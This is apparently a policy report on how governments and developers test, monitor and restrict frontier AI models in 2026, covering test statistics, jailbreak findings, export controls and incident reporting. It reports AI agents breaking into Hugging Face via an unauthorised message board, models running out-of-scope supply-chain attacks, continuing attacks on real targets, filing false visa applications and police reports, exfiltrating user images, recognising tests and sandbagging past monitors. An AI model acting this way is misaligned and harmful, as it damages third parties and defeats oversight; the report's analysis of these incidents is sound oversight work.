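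The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not. But 20 runs are too few to show that the success rate on The Last Ones doubled. Differences this small can also appear between results for a single model. UK AISI first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 on this range, according to Digital Watch, before the May figure of 3 of 10. The Zero Energy results are much firmer, because twelve successes in twelve runs put the chance of success under those conditions at no less than about 74%.

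It is harder to show statistically that a model is safe. Suppose testers ask a model for forbidden help 100 times and it refuses every time. If it has a chance *p* of complying on each attempt, the chance of 100 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^100, which equals 5% when *p* is 2.95%. A model that complies about 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one test out of twenty, so 100 refusals cannot rule out a failure rate near 3% with the usual 95% confidence.

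A 3% failure rate would mean about 30,000 failures over a million similar requests. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. Testers would need about three million runs without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $500 million, or 50 years of CAISI's present budget. A short question costs far less to test than a 15-hour attack, but no tester could do that many runs of the long, complicated tasks that worry security officials most.

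These calculations also assume that the test resembles real use and that each attempt is independent of the others. Attackers violate both assumptions because they look for weak spots and can reuse and share any they find.

### Testing the safeguards

Safeguard testers often measure how long an expert takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, instead of counting refusals. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that the time its experts needed had risen roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

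UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours, before OpenAI had finalized its safeguards. OpenAI says that it dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had commissioned confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI could not properly test that version. The episode is good evidence that government testing can make a product safer before release, but weaker evidence that the repair worked, because that claim comes from OpenAI and testers it chose.

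A second government test would have needed the final version and enough time to attack it. Developers often adjust their safeguards until shortly before launch, partly in response to what testers tell them, so the version that testers examine most thoroughly may never be released.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. It matters a great deal for tests of what a model would choose to do, but perhaps not much for tests of whether it can solve a hard problem, provided that it tries.

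UK AISI faced this difficulty in a test, published in September 2026, of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a cyber exercise. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), most runs began with a summary of earlier work, as though Astra were already partway through a long task. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the computer systems around Astra, making up their replies to its commands. When Astra detected a mistake in the simulation, the other model could go back and correct it.

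GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After the testers rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

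UK AISI named Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. Signs of a test might have led the model to behave better, or to behave more recklessly because they suggested that nobody would get hurt. The institute concluded only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. The tests also ran with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and those filters should block this kind of attack in the public product.

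OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI tested a broad range of its own work, while UK AISI built its scenarios around a type of failure that earlier incidents had revealed. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to situations chosen to elicit that failure and does not measure the share of ordinary jobs in which Astra would attack someone.

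UK AISI later ran similar simulations on more models, and most of them sometimes carried out such attacks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, often reached the limit on how much text it could handle in one run, so longer tests might have raised its attack rate.

Measurements of models' awareness are still rough. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the differences were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person asking seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but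 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer ones.

Hiding the test from the model may not be easy either. In April, UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed-off environment on its research platform and took steps to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

The most serious possibility is that a model deliberately does badly so that testers underestimate it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors and found that it could sandbag without their noticing. This does not show that Astra would do so on its own initiative, but it does weaken one defence against sandbagging, which is to check a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back.

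Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt objected that such samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is strongest for testing before release, when there is no public use to sample yet, although testers could still study how the developer's own staff use the model.

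### No agreed pass mark

Even if the statistics were excellent and the model could not detect that it was being tested, officials would still need to know what score is too dangerous, and governments and companies have not agreed on one. Krywko reports that there is no standard even for what a rigorous audit involves. Increasing the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak from a few minutes to six hours is a great improvement, but it might not delay a determined criminal group for long.

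Developers have set thresholds of their own. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber capability if, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company decided that Astra met this definition and released it with stronger safeguards. Another company could define the level differently or attach other consequences to it. The White House has not published the measures behind the US government's threshold.

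A fixed pass mark would have problems too. If officials had written a rule around The Last Ones in April, they would have had to revise it within months because one model after another finished the attack. Developers could also train their models to stay just under a published limit. A regulator would face the same difficulties, but it could at least hold every company to the same mark and announce any changes to it publicly.

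### What each side infers

Supporters of government testing can point to knowledge that private testers rarely have. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helps organisations resist cyberattacks, helped review the design of Zero Energy. After the results came out, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, compared the simulation with the real networks his agency sees. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. An outside laboratory could have run the same test, but it would have known much less about how the simulation compares with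 real companies.

There is good reason to keep testers inside government, but not to rely on them alone. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, praised OpenAI for letting outsiders test GPT-5.5 and accepted that the model might be entirely safe to release. But he complained that UK AISI could not confirm this and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute.

The spring results support his distinction between testing a model and clearing it for release. UK AISI found GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Both decisions are defensible, and UK AISI's scores could not show which was better.

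## Risks that arise before or after the release date

A pre-release test examines one version of a model shortly before launch. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, and it may stay in use for years after launch. The stages in the table often overlap, because staff may use an early version while training continues.

| Stage | What happens | What a pre-release test covers |
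|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model, often by having it practise tasks with software tools | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model for their own work, such as writing code | Nothing, unless the developer offers testers an early version |
| Testing | The developer and outside evaluators measure the model's abilities and safeguards | The version that testers receive |
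| Limited release | Selected partners get the model | That version, if the developer has not changed it since |
| Public release | Anyone can use the model, including people who want to misuse it | That version, under the conditions of the test |
| Updates | The developer changes the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use | Nothing new, unless the developer submits it again |
| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model | Nothing |

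CAISI's agreements also cover assessment after launch, but developers still usually bring in testers because they are planning a release. The best-documented incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that had no release date.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company did not intend to release.

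OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

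Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly acknowledged its involvement on 21 July.

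OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stressed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity made an internal system fail. The managers who handled the failure did not know how significant the message board was, and the tests resumed.

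Government testing before release would probably not have prevented the break-in. The June order counts its 30 days back from the planned release date, so it sets no date for testing a model that the developer does not plan to release. OpenAI could have offered the research model to CAISI anyway, but CAISI would have measured its hacking skills, which OpenAI was already doing when the agents got out. The failure was in how OpenAI confined and monitored the agents. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company had monitored much of its other work, but not these tests. An outside overseer could have found that gap only by inspecting how OpenAI ran its experiments, and NIST has announced no agreement that lets officials do that.

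### Anthropic's review and the British tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

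Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that ran the test environments. The misunderstanding had left those environments connected to the internet. One of the three models, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

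Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. These are the companies' own findings, and OpenAI's comes from a single test. If they are roughly right, a model can be more dangerous in a laboratory than in the product customers use, and a rule that applies only at launch comes too late for the period when safeguards are weakest. Launch is still a sensible time to test, because release adds millions of users, some of them hostile.

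Government testers had an accident too. UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, so it acted beyond its instructions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

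In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, which the agents had used, before publishing its account. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

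This accident complicates the case for more testing, whether voluntary or compulsory. Each new testing body is another place where people run powerful models with their safeguards off, and it needs secure computers and staff to watch the tests as they happen. CAISI would have to pay for these out of its $10 million a year. A law that made testing compulsory without funding these precautions could make accidents more likely.

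More cases emerged in the autumn. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations, including government bodies and universities, about its models' behaviour during training and testing, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that an OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September. The article adds that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

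In late September Anthropic found that its models had submitted false visa applications to the State Department and a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the models submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that officials processed none of them. The July review had searched 141,006 runs but covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could miss problems elsewhere in the company.

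Most of these incidents happened during training and tests, but ordinary internal deployment creates similar opportunities. Staff give a model access to the company's code and computers to do useful work, and they may do so long before any outsider examines the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its most capable class of model, which includes Astra, uses tools. This is a sensible rule, but OpenAI can change it because it is the company's own policy.

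### What changes after launch

OpenAI's 100-fold difference also matters after launch because it came from changing a model's surroundings, not the model itself. A developer that connects a tested model to a web browser, or rewrites its standing instructions, may change the risk considerably without any new training. Users also find ways around safeguards that worked in testing. The developer of a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, can respond by adding filters or withdrawing the model.

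Government testers can look for such weaknesses without an agreement once a model is on sale. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with CAISI, about chemistry work that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, as saying that the government has to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions". CAISI can repeat such a test whenever a developer updates its model, but it cannot order the developer to fix the problems it finds.

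### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values, or weights, that make the model work. Other people can then customise the model and run it on their own computers, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* explains. The developer can later stop offering the weights, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. They may also change the model so much that test results for the original no longer apply. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder.

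Testers can download these models too, so they do not need the developer's permission. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models this way. CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also took over the simulated company network in The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 can be downloaded, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with either kind of attack in these tests. For the comparison, the institutes had switched off outer safeguards that the public versions of the American models have.

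This weakens any system that relies on controlling releases by American companies. The lag UK AISI found for leading open-weight models was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Even if it shrinks no further, an ability found in a closed American model this December could be available in a freely downloadable model by mid-2027. Companies could still treat the test result as a warning and use those months to repair their systems, but the test would not keep criminals from getting the ability.

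A dedicated regulator would have much the same problem. It could fine an American company or forbid American businesses to use a particular foreign model, but it could not recall the copies and might not know where they are. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee also warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A law could at least require businesses to record which models they run.

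### Harms that the tests do not look for

CAISI concentrates on national security, and UK AISI stopped studying bias in 2025. Neither institute therefore checks whether a model deceives consumers, treats job applicants unfairly or harms children, or whether it will put people out of work. Testers could add some of these subjects, but a short test before launch is a poor way to assess them. A chatbot may harm a child over months of conversation, and a hiring tool's unfairness may depend on the employer's records, which the developer has never seen.

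Opponents of a new regulator reply that existing agencies and courts already handle such harms. An employer may not reject applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program screens them. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak, according to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, though Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) cautions that its impact is not yet known.

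One of OpenAI's September disclosures is a good test of this reply. In at least 53 cases, an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and sent it elsewhere, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which relays a BBC report. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company admitted that their consent did not justify what the agents did. It said it was trying to get the images removed.

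Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission could investigate whether OpenAI had misled these users about how it would protect their data, and a user who suffered real damage from the transfer of an image might sue. State breach laws are less certain to help, because they cover only certain types of information, which may not include an ordinary picture. The bigger problem is that an agency or a user has to know about the transfer before acting, and in this case they depended on OpenAI to find and announce it. Existing law is therefore better at punishing this sort of harm than at revealing it, and a pre-release test would not have revealed or punished the transfer.

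The reply is weakest on jobs, because a company that replaces its clerks with software usually breaks no law, so courts have nothing to remedy. But an AI regulator would be unlikely to control hiring either, so job losses are a poor argument for creating one. Retraining and unemployment insurance are matters for Congress and the states.

### What agreements could cover and what needs a law

Developers could close several of these gaps by signing broader agreements. They could promise to notify CAISI before letting a powerful new model use tools inside the company, and again before a major update. They could also let outsiders inspect their training and testing environments.

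At a meeting on 3 December, the companies in the White House accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The controls should ensure that models do not reach computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in July. The White House did not list Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, among the companies at the meeting.

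An agreement can also cover the investigation of an accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A company could agree to all of this in advance, but without a law it could still change its mind after an accident that might ruin it.

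The case for a legal duty is strongest for incident reporting. A developer benefits from testing because it may learn of a flaw before its customers do, but reporting an accident mostly brings it lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose incidents in 2026, which is evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. However, the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about them without anyone finding out. We don't know how many other companies have kept quiet about incidents.

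No general federal law requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour it finds in testing. Public companies must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule does not cover private companies or minor incidents. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers that reporting incidents and repairing the damage were not optional, but it named no penalty and no way of checking compliance. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

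## How concerns about a model turn into decisions

CAISI can raise concerns about a model with its developer, but it cannot order the developer to delay or withdraw the model. Officials who want to go further have to persuade the company or use a law that Congress passed for another purpose. In June 2026 the Trump administration did both. It used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a model.

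### What officials can do without a power to block

Persuasion is the easiest option because officials don't need legal authority to ask a company to fix a flaw, delay a launch or restrict customers' access. The company may agree because it shares their concern or expects something worse if it refuses.

Publishing findings puts pressure on a developer because a damaging report could cost it sales, but details of an unfixed flaw could also help attackers. In any case, by late June officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

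The government can also stop buying from a company, though the company can still sell to everyone else. The Pentagon went further when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to the news site SAN, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech, and she granted a preliminary injunction.

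The government can also use emergency powers to restrict private business. The Treasury has used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the act does not let officials control "informational materials" and would be an even weaker basis than export law for cutting off access to an AI model.

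Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before an American company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company through a private letter, and a company that disobeys risks civil and criminal penalties. Commerce had mostly used such letters for computer chips until it sent one to Anthropic.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

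Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against cyberattack requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving cyber defenders early access.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had worked with its staff to test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not say which US agency took part, how many of the hours were the government's, or whether officials had advised against the launch. No US findings from these tests appear to be public.

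Some officials expected more than testing. Trump had signed his order on reviewing frontier models a week earlier. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who say officials had told Anthropic they would treat the launch as the order's first trial. But agencies were still designing the review, so on 9 June Anthropic had nowhere to submit the model. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that the company went ahead without waiting for a planned clearinghouse that could have signed off on the release. Officials could reasonably feel that Anthropic had rushed, but it had not broken any rule.

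The warning that led to the ban came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote on X that the government had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic did not mention such a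 request in its statement, but complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

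Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could resume. They wanted answers by 26 June, but Lutnick does not seem to have replied publicly.

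On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could vet a list of institutions, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

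The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

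### How serious was the flaw?

Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that it had given the same tasks to other models, and that every one it tried, including its small and older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If this is right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. However, the comparison comes from the company with the most to lose, and a technique that works on an easy flaw might also work on a harder one.

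Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the ban and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so Lutnick's own testers apparently thought well of safeguards he had treated as inadequate. But Anthropic did not say when CAISI reached this view, and CAISI may not have seen Amazon's technique when it first tested the model.

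Officials may have worried about more than the jailbreak. On 2 June Anthropic had announced that another 150 organisations would get access to Mythos Preview, the earlier model in the Glasswing programme. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, the Washington Post reported that this expansion helped push the company towards a confrontation with the government. American officials were concerned that some partners had close links to China, and Semafor reports that they apparently had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind.

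This would make the choice of export controls easier to understand. Banning foreign users makes sense if the worry is which foreigners have the model. It is a strange response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same technique. Lutnick gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered more.

The dispute also showed that governments and companies had no common way of deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify action. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

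- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover or obtain it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, because asking a model to find and fix flaws in code is an obvious thing to try. A common scale would show the two sides where they disagree, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

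### GPT-5.6

OpenAI took a more cautious route, showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

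The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also pressed Altman personally to get approval from other agencies before even a limited release, SAN reports. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

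The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement more gently than Altman had, saying it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording understated how much control officials had, because a company can share a list of customers without asking anyone to approve it.

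Officials seem to have worried about what the model could do, and nobody publicly identified a failure in its safeguards. OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos, according to a source in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI had concluded that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a working attack on its own. One reason OpenAI gave for a phased release was that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

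OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. No law had required it to wait, but both of Anthropic's models were still off when OpenAI agreed to the restrictions, so Altman could see what might happen to a company that refused. One person familiar with the Fable 5 ban had already predicted that "Companies will not screw with the White House", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). OpenAI said a short preview was the best path to a wide release within weeks. It may have believed this because it trusted the officials, feared them, or both.

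### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The Commerce Department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national. It was also the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

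The letter relied on two provisions. One restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is a poor basis for a ban that also covered Canadian programmers and German banks. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the act requires for identifying such technology.

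The Commerce Department would also have to show that using the models counts as an export. Under its "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only answers to their questions, not the model's weights or source code.

In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The *Harvard Law Review* essay therefore considers the department's position hard to justify. If using a model is not a release, the department had no authority to stop foreigners in the country from using these models.

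The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this practice, called distillation. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can do this, with a lot of work, from the version of a program that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule explicitly excludes that version. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying as decisive for AI models but not for other programs.

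Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He points out that export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to build such a tool might therefore count as technology. This argument could justify blocking dangerous answers. Justifying a ban on all foreign use also requires showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

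Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology from abroad. Legislators would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered such use.

### A challenge without a ruling

Anthropic had little chance to contest the letter. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reasons that the company could rebut, and published accounts of the letter mention no appeal. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

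Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It claimed that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the directive exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 act and other laws. Legion also argued that the law protects Fable 5 as informational material.

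The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful. Judges are often reluctant to decide a dispute that has ended, but they sometimes do when the government could easily repeat its action. Until a judge rules or Congress changes the law, the department can send another such letter, and developers cannot be sure whether they must obey it.

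### The encryption precedent

Something similar happened in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle on the internet. Export rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, according to SAN. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech.

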